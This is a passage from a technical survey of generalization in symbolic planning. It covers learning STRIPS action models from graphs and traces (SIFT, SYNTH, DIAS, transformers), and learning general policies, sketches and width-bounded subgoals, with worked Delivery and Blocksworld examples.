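The three benchmarks also do not test Geffner's proposal directly. Each of their languages is a vocabulary for a single task and, unlike PDDL, cannot describe arbitrary objects and relations. A later version of the study, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, argues that generalisation requires both that the available policies include one that generalises and that the search can find it. It concludes that the earlier programming languages could express much the same policies as networks. A language should then help when it can express a general policy that the network cannot, or when it makes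 such a policy easier to find. Being able to prove a policy correct is a separate advantage that this comparison does not affect.

Rajabpour and colleagues propose tests that require algorithms with a stack or a queue, data structures that networks have difficulty learning to use. Their example, SparseMaze, has corridors two cells wide, so following a wall no longer works well. A recurrent network trained with PPO scored 0.09 on mazes of 20 × 20 cells and 0.11 on 100 × 100. They also searched for programs with FunSearch, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, which explores all cells one step away, then two steps away, and so on. This program scored 1.00 on both sizes.

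However, the program could read the positions of all the walls and the goal, while the network received only local observations. The study criticises this kind of unequal comparison elsewhere. The network also failed on the training mazes, so its result is not evidence about generalisation. The language model's training data very likely contained many examples of breadth-first search, so the system was not discovering the algorithm from the mazes alone.

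A fairer test would give both methods the same information and include networks that master the small mazes. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) comes closer to including such networks. Its models found shortest paths on unseen maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than in training. Extra computation at test time improved performance but did not remove this failure. The test should also include specialised designs such as the shortest-path network of Nerem and colleagues.

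## Learning the rules of a domain

Geffner's case for target languages assumes that programs can learn descriptions in a formal language without people writing them. An obvious test is to learn the action model, which consists of the predicates and action schemas that determine what every action does. People still usually write this model by hand. A program that learned it from a few small instances could pass it to a planner, which could then search for solutions to instances of any size.

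The data for this task contain neither predicates nor schemas. In Delivery, for example, the data might list the actions an agent took without showing that a property such as holding(p) exists or that pick makes it true. Geffner and his colleagues developed most of the methods below and tested them largely on the same dozen or so familiar planning domains.

### Working backwards from a graph

An action model and an instance together determine a graph. Its nodes are the states, and an arrow leads from one state to another if an action turns the first into the second. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, pose the inverse problem. Given one or more graphs, the task is to find the simplest domain, and an instance for each graph, that would produce graphs of the same shape. The nodes in the input carry no information about the states, and the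 arrows have at most a label for the type of action, such as "pick".

One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs one at a time and may never put a disk on a smaller one. With three disks and three pegs, the graph has 27 nodes and 78 arrows, all with the same label. The program is limited to small domains, which in this example could have one action schema with up to three arguments, up to five predicates that change, and up to seven objects. For each exact combination of sizes, it encodes whether such a domain produces this graph as a logical formula. One variable in the formula might stand for "this atom is a precondition of this schema". A program called a SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula.

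Bonet and Geffner tried 639 of the 6,390 combinations. The solver proved 614 impossible and reached its limits on 24. The remaining one produced a domain after 1,692 seconds. In readable terms, its single schema moves a disk d from one object to another:

- *Preconditions:* d is on the first object, nothing is on d or on the second object, and both objects are bigger than d.
- *Effects:* d is on the second object instead of the first, so the first is now clear and the second is not.

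Pegs count as objects bigger than every disk. The graph contained no information about disks, pegs or sizes, yet the domain also accounted for the graphs of the puzzle with four disks and with four pegs. Geffner gives a later solution, also learned from one three-disk graph, with a single changing predicate p. If x and y are different, p(x, y) means that y is on x, while p(x, x) means that x is clear. A person would be unlikely to write it this way, but it is correct for any number of disks and pegs.

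A domain that fits the training graph can still be wrong. Bonet and Geffner also used the graph of an agent moving on a four-by-three grid, and allowed at most as many schemas as labels.

| Labels on the arrows | Domains that fit the graph | Failed on test graphs | Passed | Test unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, down, left, right | 229 | 141 | 78 | 10 |
| Horizontal, vertical | 68 | 4 | 62 | 2 |
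| Move | 30 | 0 | 28 | 2 |

With fewer schemas, each one has to account for more of the moves. The figures therefore support Geffner's view that compact descriptions generalise, although they come from one very simple domain.

Preferring short descriptions worked only once the language had schemas and relations that many transitions could share. Bonet and Geffner had first tried to describe the states of a single instance with as few true-or-false variables as possible, without schemas. Five such variables are enough to tell 27 states apart, but the resulting codes have no useful meaning.

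The method needs complete graphs without errors, and it cannot handle more than a few hundred states.

### SIFT and the alternation test

*Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) describes a much faster program called SIFT. It learns from *action traces*, which list an agent's actions in order. The traces give every action with all its arguments, as in pick(p1, c13), but contain nothing about the states.

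SIFT describes a predicate by the actions that change it. In Delivery, only pick and drop change holding(p), and the package is the first argument of both, so SIFT represents this predicate as the set {pick[1], drop[1]}. Each member is an *action pattern*, an action name with the positions of the relevant arguments. The predicate package-at(p, c) becomes {pick[1, 2], drop[1, 2]}. The number of such sets is finite, so SIFT can test them one by one without any information about what they mean.

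The test assumes that every effect really changes the state. An action can then make holding(p1) true only if it was false before. The changes to any atom must therefore alternate between becoming true and becoming false. Each pattern also has a fixed sign, so if pick makes the atom true once, it always does. Consider this trace:

pick(p1, c13), move(c13, c23), drop(p1, c23), pick(p1, c23)

| Candidate predicate | Actions that would change it for p1 | Result |
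|---|---|---|
| {pick[1], drop[1]} | pick, drop, pick | Passes, with opposite signs for pick and drop |
| {pick[1]} | pick, pick | Fails, because pick would need both signs |
| {drop[1]} | drop | Passes |

The first candidate means "the agent is holding p1" if pick makes it true, and "p1 is on the floor" if drop does. Either version works. The third candidate matches nothing in Delivery and passes only because the trace is short. When the agent drops p1 a second time, one drop follows another and the candidate fails.

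SIFT rules out most of the possible sets by inferring object types from the traces. In Gripper, two-argument predicates alone would give 16,383 candidates, but separating balls, rooms and grippers by type and ignoring duplicates leaves only 12.

The signs of the surviving candidates determine which atoms are true at each point of a trace. SIFT then treats an atom as a precondition of an action if it had the same value every time the agent used that action. The alternation test cannot detect predicates that never change, such as *adjacent*, so SIFT replaces them with a list of the argument combinations that occurred with each action. Each new instance needs its own list.

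### What SIFT guarantees and where it fails

The predicates of the true domain pass the test on any set of traces. Gösgens and colleagues also prove that for every domain there is a finite set of traces that eliminates all the wrong candidates. The learned domain is then equivalent to the true one in instances of every size. The proof assumes a STRIPS domain whose effects always change the state, traces without errors, and information about which traces pass through the same state. It does not show how to tell when a set of traces is sufficient, which may be undecidable in general.

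The researchers therefore also tested SIFT on 14 domains, with five random traces for each. The table shows results for seven of these domains, averaged over 25 runs.

| Domain | Actions per trace | Candidates tested | Candidates left | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 350 | 62 | 5 | 100% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 25 | 134 | 4 | 100% |
| Sliding puzzle | 200 | 912 | 26 | 100% |
| Grid | 10,000 | 290 | 29.7 | 0% |
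| Grid with an added lock action | 800 | 1,042 | 7 | 100% |
| Sokoban | 10,000 | 352 | 126.2 | 4% |
| Sokoban with an added pull action | 300 | 20,740 | 3 | 100% |

SIFT passed all the tests in 12 of the 14 domains. It usually finds more predicates than the original domain has, but the extra ones are correct. In Blocksworld, for instance, one of them holds between two blocks if either is directly on the other. The test instances were only slightly larger than the training instances (ten Hanoi disks instead of nine, for example), so the evidence that the results hold for much larger instances comes mainly from the proof.

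The amount of data also matters. In Delivery, SIFT passed 36 per cent of the tests with one trace and 84 per cent with three.

In Sokoban, random moves soon push boxes into corners, so the rest of the trace covers only the few situations still reachable. Adding a pull action lets the agent undo its pushes, and traces of 300 actions are then enough.

Dead ends also cause problems in Grid, but no number of plain traces would solve them there, because each trace opens a given lock only once, from one neighbouring cell. SIFT therefore cannot infer that opening the lock from another cell leads to the same state. When the data marked identical states, SIFT learned both Grid and Sokoban correctly in every run.

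### SYNTH and unnamed objects

Complete action arguments give the learner a lot of information. In the sliding puzzle, SIFT receives actions such as up(t7, c5, c1), which name the tile and both cells, whereas a person playing on a computer might only press "up". *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) describes SYNTH, which can learn from such incomplete actions because it also observes the states.

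SYNTH looks for descriptions that identify the missing objects. Suppose the states of a three-by-three puzzle give only the positions of the tiles, and "up" moves the empty space up. The program builds each description one atom at a time and checks it in every state where the agent used the action. "A cell with a tile in it" fits eight cells, so it doesn't identify any of them. The following descriptions each fit exactly one object:

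1. z₁ is the cell with no tile in it.
2. z₂ is the cell above z₁.
3. z₃ is the tile in z₂.

If the centre is empty and tile 2 is above it, z₁ is the centre, z₂ is the top middle cell and z₃ is tile 2. SYNTH finds the effects of each move by comparing the states before and after it. Here, z₃ is now in z₁ and no longer in z₂. If the empty space is in the top row, no cell fits the description of z₂, so "up" is not available. The same rule works on a board of any size.

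SYNTH requires each missing object to be determined by the named arguments and the objects already found. Jansen and colleagues prove that a suitable finite set of traces is enough to learn an equivalent domain if the original domain meets this condition. In their experiments, SYNTH correctly learned all 14 domains, including Grid and Sokoban, from one trace each, although the traces contained only about half of the original arguments. It also succeeded in four domains after the researchers removed some predicates from the states, such as the one that marks the empty cell in the sliding puzzle.

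The researchers chose instances and traces large enough for SYNTH to succeed. In a version of the sliding puzzle with separate row and column coordinates, SYNTH needed a five-by-five board. On smaller boards, it found descriptions that fitted the training trace but were wrong in general. Several hypotheses can therefore fit the same data even when they are expressed in a formal language.

SIFT can invent predicates when given the arguments, and SYNTH can find arguments when given the predicates. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) extends both programs. The extended SYNTH learned a correct domain in every case, using significantly fewer observed predicates than the original. SYNTH still cannot learn some simple rules, such as those for an agent that takes up two cells.

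### DIAS and learning by gradient descent

SIFT discards a candidate as soon as one observation contradicts it, so a single error in the data can eliminate a correct predicate. Gradient descent might tolerate such errors better, and a component trained this way could become part of a larger neural network. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* presents DIAS, a system trained by gradient descent. Its input includes complete states and the names of the actions, but not which objects an action involves or how many.

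DIAS gives every action name five slots for objects. A graph network takes as input the atoms of a state and the changes that follow, and an attention mechanism uses its output to assign objects to the slots. For every atom that the slots could form, DIAS learns the probabilities that the atom is a precondition, becomes true or becomes false. It uses these probabilities to predict the next state and is trained to reduce the prediction error. Further terms in the loss favour few effects and many preconditions. After training, the preconditions and effects with a probability above one half go into an ordinary action schema. For pick in Delivery, one slot should contain the package and another the cell, and the effects should include holding the package.

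Bonet and Geffner report in their tutorial that DIAS learned 12 of 13 domains accurately in most of ten runs. The current version of the DIAS paper has 14 domains and slightly different results. DIAS learned nine of them perfectly in every run, Hanoi and Logistics in nine of ten runs, and Sokoban in two runs, but it never learned two versions of Satellite perfectly. L1, a symbolic program for the same task, learned 6 of 13 domains from one trace each.

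Dead ends were again the problem in Sokoban, and DIAS always learned the version with a pull action. In the standard version of Satellite, some actions, such as taking a picture the satellite already has, change nothing. This breaks the assumption that effects always change the state.

In the one failed Logistics run, DIAS learned that a vehicle can unload a package only if the city has a second location that is not an airport, a condition that always held in the training instance. Networks make similar mistakes when several functions fit the training data, but here the researchers could read the mistake directly in the learned schema.

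DIAS tolerates only a little noise. With an average of one wrong atom per transition, it did not learn Blocksworld or Logistics exactly in any of five runs. It learned Delivery and the sliding puzzle exactly in every run, even with an average of two wrong atoms per transition.

One experiment compares a formal language with a more flexible network. The researchers kept DIAS's selection of objects and preconditions but replaced the STRIPS effects with a small neural network, much as in RIMs. This version can express effects that depend on the state, which STRIPS cannot. It learned the rules exactly in 82 of 140 runs, compared with 110 for DIAS. It succeeded more often in Sokoban, in five runs instead of two, but never in Driverlog, Logistics or Spanner. The more restrictive language therefore made learning more reliable in domains that it fits. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because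 the researchers tuned the settings only for DIAS.

### Transformers that read action traces

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) tests whether a transformer can learn an action model by predicting, for each action in a trace, whether the agent could have taken it at that point.

Every ground action is a separate symbol, so the input does not show that stack(A, B) and stack(B, C) are the same type of action. Training and testing also use the same objects, so the study tests generalisation to longer traces and new initial states and goals, but not to new numbers of objects.

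In most domains, the training set had 100,000 traces of up to 50 actions, and the test traces had up to 200. The researchers compared three versions of the transformer. Two use standard attention with different ways of encoding the position of each action, known as sinusoidal and rotary encodings. The third uses no position encoding and replaces standard attention with *stick-breaking attention*, which favours the most recent relevant action. If S(i, j) is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant action j is to the later action i, the weight of action j is

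S(i, j) × the product of (1 − S(i, k)) over all actions k between j and i.

In Delivery, for example, the agent can drop p1 only if it is holding p1, which depends on the last action that changed holding(p1). Suppose the agent has picked up p1, dropped it, picked it up again and then walked some distance. If the network gives a score of 0.9 to the pick-ups and the drop and 0 to the moves, the second pick-up gets a weight of 0.9, the drop 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the first pick-up 0.009. Another hundred moves would not change these weights. In standard attention, every earlier action gets positive weight and the weights add up to 1, so additional moves take weight away from the second pick-up. This probably contributes to the standard versions' problems on long traces.

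### Extracting a model from the network

To turn a trained network into a STRIPS model, the researchers added artificial actions to the traces. An action init-p at the start of a trace makes the atom p true. An action test-p at the end changes nothing and is possible only if p is true. After training, they can add test-p to any part of a trace and check whether the network predicts that the action is possible. Doing this for every atom reconstructs the whole state.

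Counting then gives each action's preconditions and effects. An atom becomes a precondition if it was true in at least 95 per cent of the reconstructed states where the agent took the action. The effects are the changes that most often follow the action. An ordinary planner then uses the resulting model to solve new problems.

The table shows the results for Blocksworld with eight blocks. The first two columns give the share of traces that the network classified correctly. The last two give the share of problems that the planner solved with a model extracted from short or from long traces.

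| Attention | Training traces | Long traces | Planning, model from short traces | Planning, model from long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick-breaking | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard, sinusoidal positions | 0.994 | 0.237 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard, rotary positions | 0.998 | 0.363 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The other four domains (Ferry, Logistics, a maze and the sliding puzzle) gave similar results. Stick-breaking attention classified at least 95.8 per cent of the long traces correctly, and the standard versions at most 57.8 per cent. But models extracted from the standard networks on short traces solved at least 98 per cent of the planning problems in every domain.

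The scores on long traces may understate the standard networks' accuracy, because a trace counts as correct only if the network is right about every action in it. A network that is right about 99 per cent of actions, with independent errors, would classify only 37 per cent of 100-action traces correctly. However, the extraction method tolerates occasional errors, and it still produced useless models from the long traces in Blocksworld. The standard networks must therefore misrepresent the state fairly often as traces get longer.

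### Architecture and language

All three networks fitted the training traces almost perfectly, but only the one with stick-breaking attention stayed accurate on traces four times as long. This kind of attention suits STRIPS, where an atom's value depends only on the last action that changed it.

Building more of STRIPS into the architecture did not help further. Núñez-Molina and colleagues also designed a *STRIPS Transformer*, in which each attention head represents one atom and each weight represents whether that atom is a precondition or an effect of a given action. They prove that it can represent any STRIPS model of this kind exactly. In Blocksworld with eight blocks, however, it correctly classified an average of only 54 per cent of the training traces and 29 per cent of the long traces over three runs. In the larger maze, the planner solved no problems with its models, compared with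 98 per cent with those learned using stick-breaking attention.

The researchers suspect that gradient descent has more trouble finding good weights in this design. When the STRIPS Transformer fit the training traces well, it usually did well on the long traces too. The comparison is not quite equal, because the STRIPS Transformer's traces ended with tests for only the goal atoms, while the stick-breaking network's had a test for every atom. Even so, the low scores on the training traces again show that training can fail to find the right solution even when the architecture can represent it.

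The extracted models are better evidence for the language. On short traces, the standard networks had learned enough to determine the correct preconditions and effects. Once these are written in STRIPS, plan length no longer matters, because the semantics applies the same rules at every step. The networks had no such guarantee, and their predictions became unreliable on longer traces.

This success depended on information from people. The researchers supplied the complete list of atoms for these networks, and the tests at the end of each training trace showed which atoms were true. They also knew that the hidden rules were in STRIPS form. If an action's effect had depended on the state, taking the most frequent change would have produced a wrong model.

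SIFT needs no list of atoms and learns only from actions that succeeded. When all the arguments were visible, it learned Blocksworld from five traces of 85 actions each, and its schemas apply to any number of blocks. The transformer's 128 separate actions for eight blocks do not apply to a ninth block. To get a general schema for stacking, Núñez-Molina and colleagues replaced the block names in the extracted model with variables.

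## Learning policies and subgoals that hold for every instance

A program that has learned an action model still needs a planner to search for a solution to each new instance. A general policy avoids that search by permitting only steps that lead to the goal. Geffner's two rules for clearing a block are such a policy, written in a language that works for any planning domain. Programs can learn policies in this language, and researchers have proved some of the learned policies correct for every instance.

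### Policy rules on small instances

In a rule C ↦ E, the conditions C test whether a Boolean feature is true or false, or whether a numerical feature n is zero or positive. The effects E can include n↓ (n decreases), n↑ (n increases) and n? (n can change in any way or stay the same). As before, features that E does not mention must keep their values.

The rules for clearing a block x were {¬H, n > 0} ↦ {H, n↓} and {H, n > 0} ↦ {¬H}, where H means that the agent holds a block and n counts the blocks above x. Suppose A is on B and B is on x, so n = 2. The first rule permits picking up A, which lowers n to 1. The second permits putting A on the table but not back on B, because that would raise n to 2 and the rule's effect does not include a change in n. The agent then picks up B, and x is clear. If the second rule's effect were {¬H, n?}, which allows n to change, the agent could pick up A and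 put it back forever.

Geffner gives four rules for Delivery. H means that the agent holds a package, p is the distance to the nearest undelivered package, t is the distance to the target, and n is the number of undelivered packages. A held package still counts as undelivered and has distance 0.

1. {¬H, p > 0} ↦ {p↓, t?}: walk towards the nearest package.
2. {¬H, p = 0} ↦ {H}: pick it up.
3. {H, t > 0} ↦ {t↓}: walk towards the target.
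4. {H, n > 0, t = 0} ↦ {¬H, n↓, p?}: drop the package.

In the three-by-three grid from the beginning, the agent is in the top left corner, the package is in the top right and the target is in the bottom right. The policy runs on this grid as follows.

| Action | Rule | H | p | t | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | no | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | no | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
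| Pick up | 2 | yes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Down | 3 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Down | 3 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop | 4 | no | any | 0 | 0 |

On the nine-by-nine grid, the distances can reach 16 and n starts at 4. The rules stay the same, because they test only whether a number is zero and whether it goes up or down. After each drop, p becomes the distance to the next package and rule 1 applies again.

Francès and colleagues point out that rule 1 fails without the t?, because walking towards a package can also change the distance to the target. On a grid, every move changes that distance by one, so without t?, the rule would never permit a move.

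### Building features from predicates

People chose the features in these examples. To let a program choose them, Francès and colleagues use a fixed grammar to generate a large pool of candidates from the domain's predicates. The grammar builds *concepts*, which pick out sets of objects, and *roles*, which pick out pairs of objects. A predicate such as `clear` gives a concept, and a predicate such as `on` gives a role. The grammar also includes a second copy of each predicate that appears in the goal.

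The feature "number of blocks above x" takes three steps:

1. The role on contains every pair of blocks where the first is directly on the second.
2. Its transitive closure on⁺ contains every pair where the first is anywhere above the second.
3. The concept ∃on⁺.{x} contains every block that on⁺ relates to x, and the feature is the size of this set.

The complexity of a feature is the number of symbols in its expression, here four: ∃, the closure, on and x. Other operations take complements and intersections, or compare a role with its goal version. In Gripper, where a robot moves balls between rooms, comparing each ball's location with its goal location gives the number of balls still out of place. Another kind of feature measures the shortest distance between two concepts along a role, such as the number of cell-to-cell steps from the agent to the nearest package.

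The program generates every feature up to a complexity limit, usually 8, and drops any that have the same values as a simpler one in all the training states. In the 2021 experiments this left between 188 and 1,896 features per domain. Apart from additions such as transitive closure and distances, the grammar has roughly the same limits as two-variable counting logic.

### Learning as a satisfiability problem

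The learner now has to label each step in the training instances as good or bad and, at the same time, select features that distinguish the good steps from the bad ones. Francès and colleagues write both choices as one logical formula. In it, good(s, s′) means that the policy permits the step from state s to state s′, select(f) means that the policy uses feature f, and dist(s, d) means that state s is given the number d.

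| Constraint | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Every solvable non-goal state has a good step | good(s, s′) for at least one next state s′ |
| No good step enters a dead end | ¬good(s, s′) if s′ is a dead end |
| Each state has one number, between its shortest distance D(s) to the goal and twice that | exactly one dist(s, d), with D(s) ≤ d ≤ 2D(s) |
| Good steps lower the number | good(s, s′) ∧ dist(s, d) ∧ dist(s′, d′) → d′ < d |
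| Selected features tell goal states from others | select(f) for some f that is zero or false in only one of the two states |
| Selected features tell good steps from bad ones | good(s, s′) ∧ ¬good(t, t′) → select(f) for some f with Δf(s, s′) ≠ Δf(t, t′) |

Here Δf is the direction in which f changes. The first, second and fourth constraints make the policy closed, safe and acyclic on the training instances. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints and minimise the total cost of the selected features.

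The last constraint forces the learner to find useful features. In the block-clearing task, suppose the solver labels picking up a block above x as good and picking up a block from another tower as bad. Both actions make H true, so the learner needs another feature to distinguish them. The number of blocks above x works because only the good action decreases it.

Once the solver finishes, each good step becomes a rule. Its conditions record which selected features are zero or false before the step, and its effects record how the selected features change.

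The learner receives no example plans and may choose solutions up to twice as long as the shortest. This reduces the conflict between short plans and general policies. The policy it learned for Gripper carries the balls one at a time, although the robot has two grippers. With four balls this takes 15 actions instead of 11.

| Domain | Training instances | Largest instance | Steps | Features in pool | Features selected | Rules | Time |
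|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 1 | 4 balls | 1,140 | 835 | 3 | 4 | 2 s |
| Spanner | 3 | 10 spanners | 10,777 | 764 | 3 | 2 | 32 s |
| Blocksworld | 2 | 5 blocks | 4,275 | 1,896 | 3 | 1 | 80 s |
| Delivery | 2 | 4 × 4 cells | 42,473 | 1,373 | 4 | 6 | 3,071 s |

The single Blocksworld rule has four alternative effects. It solved 100 test instances with 10 to 30 blocks, and Francès and colleagues proved it correct for any number of blocks.

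If the pool contains a suitable policy for the training instances, the solver is guaranteed to find one, given enough time. However, the formula covers every reachable state, and the number of constraints that separate good from bad steps grows with the square of the number of steps. Merging steps that the features do not distinguish reduces 1,140 steps to 61 in Gripper. In Delivery, 5,442 steps remain after merging, and the formula still has 38.2 million clauses.

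*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) extends the approach to actions with several possible outcomes. The learner searches for rules that solve a classical version of each training problem and for constraints that keep the policy safe.

### Ruling out endless paths

The numbers d rule out cycles only in the training instances. Bonet and Geffner give a test that excludes cycles in every instance, using only the rules. A feature is *monotone* if no rule increases it or no rule decreases it. Since numerical features are whole numbers with lower and upper limits in each instance, a monotone feature can change only finitely often. Monotone features have rank 0. A feature gets a higher rank if it is monotone as long as some lower-ranked feature stays the same.

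The four Delivery rules pass the test.

| Feature | Rank | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0 | No rule increases n |
| H | 1 | While n stays the same, H can only become true (rule 2) |
| p | 1 | While n stays the same, p can only decrease (rule 1) |
| t | 2 | While p stays the same, t can only decrease (rule 3) |

Since n changes only finitely many times, H and p do too, and therefore so does t. Every rule changes at least one feature, so no path can go on forever. The faulty block-clearing policy with n? fails the test because its rules can change both H and n in either direction and no feature gets rank 0.

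This argument does not use the meaning of the features, so it holds on any grid. An older test called Sieve takes time exponential in the number of features, whereas the ranking takes polynomial time. The ranking fails to identify some policies that terminate, but it is simple enough to build into the learning process.

A terminating policy can still stop in a non-goal state, so proving that it solves a whole class of problems also requires proving that it is closed and safe, which takes knowledge of the domain. In Delivery, an agent with an empty hand is either in the same cell as an undelivered package, which it can pick up, or has a neighbouring cell that is closer to one. An agent holding a package is either at the target, where it can drop the package, or has a neighbouring cell that is closer to the target. Some rule therefore always applies, provided that the agent can reach every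 package and the target, so the policy is closed. It is also safe, because Delivery has no dead ends.

Such proofs can depend on small details of the domain. In Spanner, one learned rule moves the agent on from an empty location, but specifies this step only as {e?}, where e means that the location is empty. This works because moving is the only action available there. If the domain also had a wait action, the rule would allow the agent to wait forever. The rule would also fail the ranking test, since it does not require any feature to change.

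### Learning from example plans

In Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method, a planner solves some training instances and the steps of its plans count as good, so a solver no longer has to choose the good steps. The learner only has to choose features, which is a *hitting set problem*: given many sets, choose items with low total weight so that every set contains at least one of them. Here the items are features, and each set represents a requirement on the policy.

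- For each good step, the policy needs a feature that changes.
- For each pair of a good and a bad step, it needs a feature that changes differently.
- For each pair of a goal and a non-goal state, it needs a feature that is zero or false in only one.

Picking up the package in Delivery changes H but none of p, t and n, so a policy built from only these four features must include H. With a larger pool, a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that meets the most remaining requirements relative to its complexity. Each time, it also adds any lower-ranked features needed for the termination test, so the resulting policy always terminates.

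The program then runs the policy on the training instances. If the policy gets stuck, the planner supplies a good step from that state. If the policy enters a dead end, the program marks the last step as bad. Either way, the program chooses the features again. Dead ends required few corrections. One bad step was enough in Spanner, and four were enough in a small version of Sokoban.

The earlier method used pools of at most about 2,000 features, while the new one handled up to 262,509. It could also learn from instances with millions of reachable states because it did not need to list those states. For Delivery, it chose from 13,904 features and took 135 seconds. The final policy came from a single plan with 23 good steps. However, the procedure may now fail even when the pool contains a general policy, because the planner's steps may not fit one.

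Bonet and Geffner tried 34 domains and found policies that solved all the training instances in 20, often by generalising one plan. They tested 14 of the policies on much larger instances. In Blocksworld with a gripper, for example, the training instances had 10 blocks and the test instances had 20 to 45. Thirteen of the policies solved every test instance, but the one for Childsnack solved only 41.7 per cent. These figures include some help from search, because in some states no single step matched a rule and the program looked for a sequence of steps that did.

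The method failed in the other 14 domains. In 11 of them, including Logistics and Rovers, the planner's solution contained a step that changed no feature in the pool, so no acceptable rule could permit it. In Rovers this happened with the first plan, even though the pool had 190,064 features. Bonet and Geffner believe that most of these domains need features beyond two-variable counting logic, in which case larger expressions in the same grammar would not help. Their Logistics results fit this explanation, since the method found policies for versions with one truck or one package but not for the full domain.

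The other three failures, in Freecell (a card game), Satellite and one version of Blocksworld, were timeouts after 12 hours, so their cause is less clear. The language probably didn't cause the Blocksworld failure, because Francès and colleagues had learned a correct policy for a similar version that treats the table as an object.

### Working backwards from goals

Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, learn rules without a pool of features. Their program, MOOSE, takes the goal atoms of a training problem one at a time and finds a shortest plan for each. It then works backwards through the plan to find out which atoms each action depended on. If g is the set of atoms needed after an action, the set needed before it is

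(g \ add) ∪ pre,

where add contains the atoms that the action makes true and pre contains its preconditions.

In their example, a robot in the kitchen has to fetch a cake from the backyard and can move between any two places in one action. The plan is to go to the backyard, pick up the cake, go back and put it down.

| Actions still to come | Atoms needed |
|---|---|
| Put down | Robot in kitchen, holding cake |
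| Go back, put down | Robot in backyard, holding cake |
| Pick up, go back, put down | Robot in backyard, cake in backyard, hand free |
| All four | Robot in kitchen, cake in backyard, hand free |

The kitchen also contains a dog, which the table omits because the plan does not depend on it. MOOSE replaces the cake and the places with variables, so each row becomes a rule for moving any object between any two places. In a new problem, it finds rules that match a goal atom that is not yet true, carries out the one with the shortest action sequence, and repeats.

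Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable finite training set exists for a class of problems in which taking the goal atoms in any order, and following any shortest plan for each, always leads to the full goal. There must also be a fixed limit on the length of these plans. The proof's bound on the size of the training problems is exponential in the size of the domain.

Many domains fall outside the class. In Blocksworld, putting A on B first may mean taking A off again to put B on C. Delivery fails because a move covers only one cell. A package 20 cells from the target needs a rule with 20 moves, so the rules from any finite training set only cover distances up to some limit. The four-rule policy covers all distances with p↓ and t↓.

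Chen and colleagues ran the one-atom-at-a-time procedure on 38 competition domains to see how common independent goals are. It returned answers for 1,184 problems, and 590 of those answers were valid plans. In 13 domains, every answer was valid.

They trained MOOSE five times on eight domains that suit it better, after removing route-finding from Rovers and Transport. It solved every test problem except in Logistics, where two of the five programs each failed on one. The planner LAMA and an earlier learning method solved over 20 per cent fewer problems. MOOSE succeeded in Logistics, where the hitting-set method failed. One likely reason is that MOOSE's rules can use as many variables as necessary to link a package, a truck, a location and a city.

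### Sketches and width

A policy has to determine every step, including the route to each package. A *sketch* uses the same kind of rules but allows several actions to bring about the change. Geffner's shortest sketch for Delivery has one rule:

{n > 0} ↦ {n↓}

It sets the subgoal of delivering one more package and leaves the rest to a search. A second sketch splits this into two subgoals, getting hold of a package and delivering it:

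{¬H} ↦ {H}

{H, n > 0} ↦ {¬H, n↓}

*Width* measures how hard the subgoals are to reach. It comes from a family of searches called IW(k), for "iterated width". IW(1) explores states one action away, then two actions away, and so on, but keeps a state only if it makes some atom true for the first time in the search. IW(2) keeps a state if it makes some pair of atoms true together for the first time.

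On the three-by-three grid, IW(1) finds a way to pick up the package, since every step makes a new atom true: agent-at(c12), then agent-at(c13), then holding(p1). It cannot then find a way to the target. The agent can reach c23 without the package in three actions, but needs four to get there with it. By then agent-at(c23) is no longer new, so IW(1) discards the state. IW(2) keeps it because the pair agent-at(c23) and holding(p1) is new.

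*Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2022) defines a problem's width as the smallest k for which there is a chain of atom sets, each with at most k atoms, that meets three conditions. The first set is true at the start. Any shortest plan for one set can be extended by one action into a shortest plan for the next. Any shortest plan for the last set is a shortest plan for the whole problem. IW(k) always finds a shortest plan if the width is at most k.

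The one-rule sketch has width 2, because the search must track the agent's position and the package together. The two-rule sketch has width 1, because if the search starts with the package in hand, agent-at(c23) is new when the agent gets there. The four-rule policy has width 0, because every subgoal is one step away.

With N atoms, IW(k) expands at most Nᵏ states. The nine-by-nine grid with four packages has about 3.7 billion states but only 410 atoms that can change, so IW(1) expands at most 410 states and IW(2) at most 168,100. For a terminating sketch of width k with F features, the total time is at most proportional to b · N^(F + 2k − 1), where b is the largest number of actions available in a state. For a fixed sketch, this bound is polynomial in N and b.

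Drexler and colleagues learn sketches much as Francès and colleagues learn policies. The user supplies some instances, a width limit and a maximum number of rules. The solver must give every solvable non-goal state a subgoal within the width limit, and a rule must match every state where a shortest plan for that subgoal can end. If a rule also matches a dead end, a chosen subgoal must be closer than the dead end, so that the search stops before reaching it. The sketch must also terminate.

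This method also needs every reachable state of its training instances. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it was faster than MOOSE in three of the simpler domains but learned nothing in three others within 12 hours.

### Abstracted width

Even IW(1) takes a lot of computation in very large instances. With 488 blocks, there are 237,656 possible atoms of the form on(x, y). *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* introduces Abstracted IW(1), which needs less computation because it replaces all but one object in each atom with its type. The atom on(b1, b2) becomes "b1 is on some block" and "some block is on b2", and counts as new if either of these is new. That leaves 976 possibilities, so the computation grows with the number of objects instead of the number of pairs. Atoms that appear in the goal keep all their objects.

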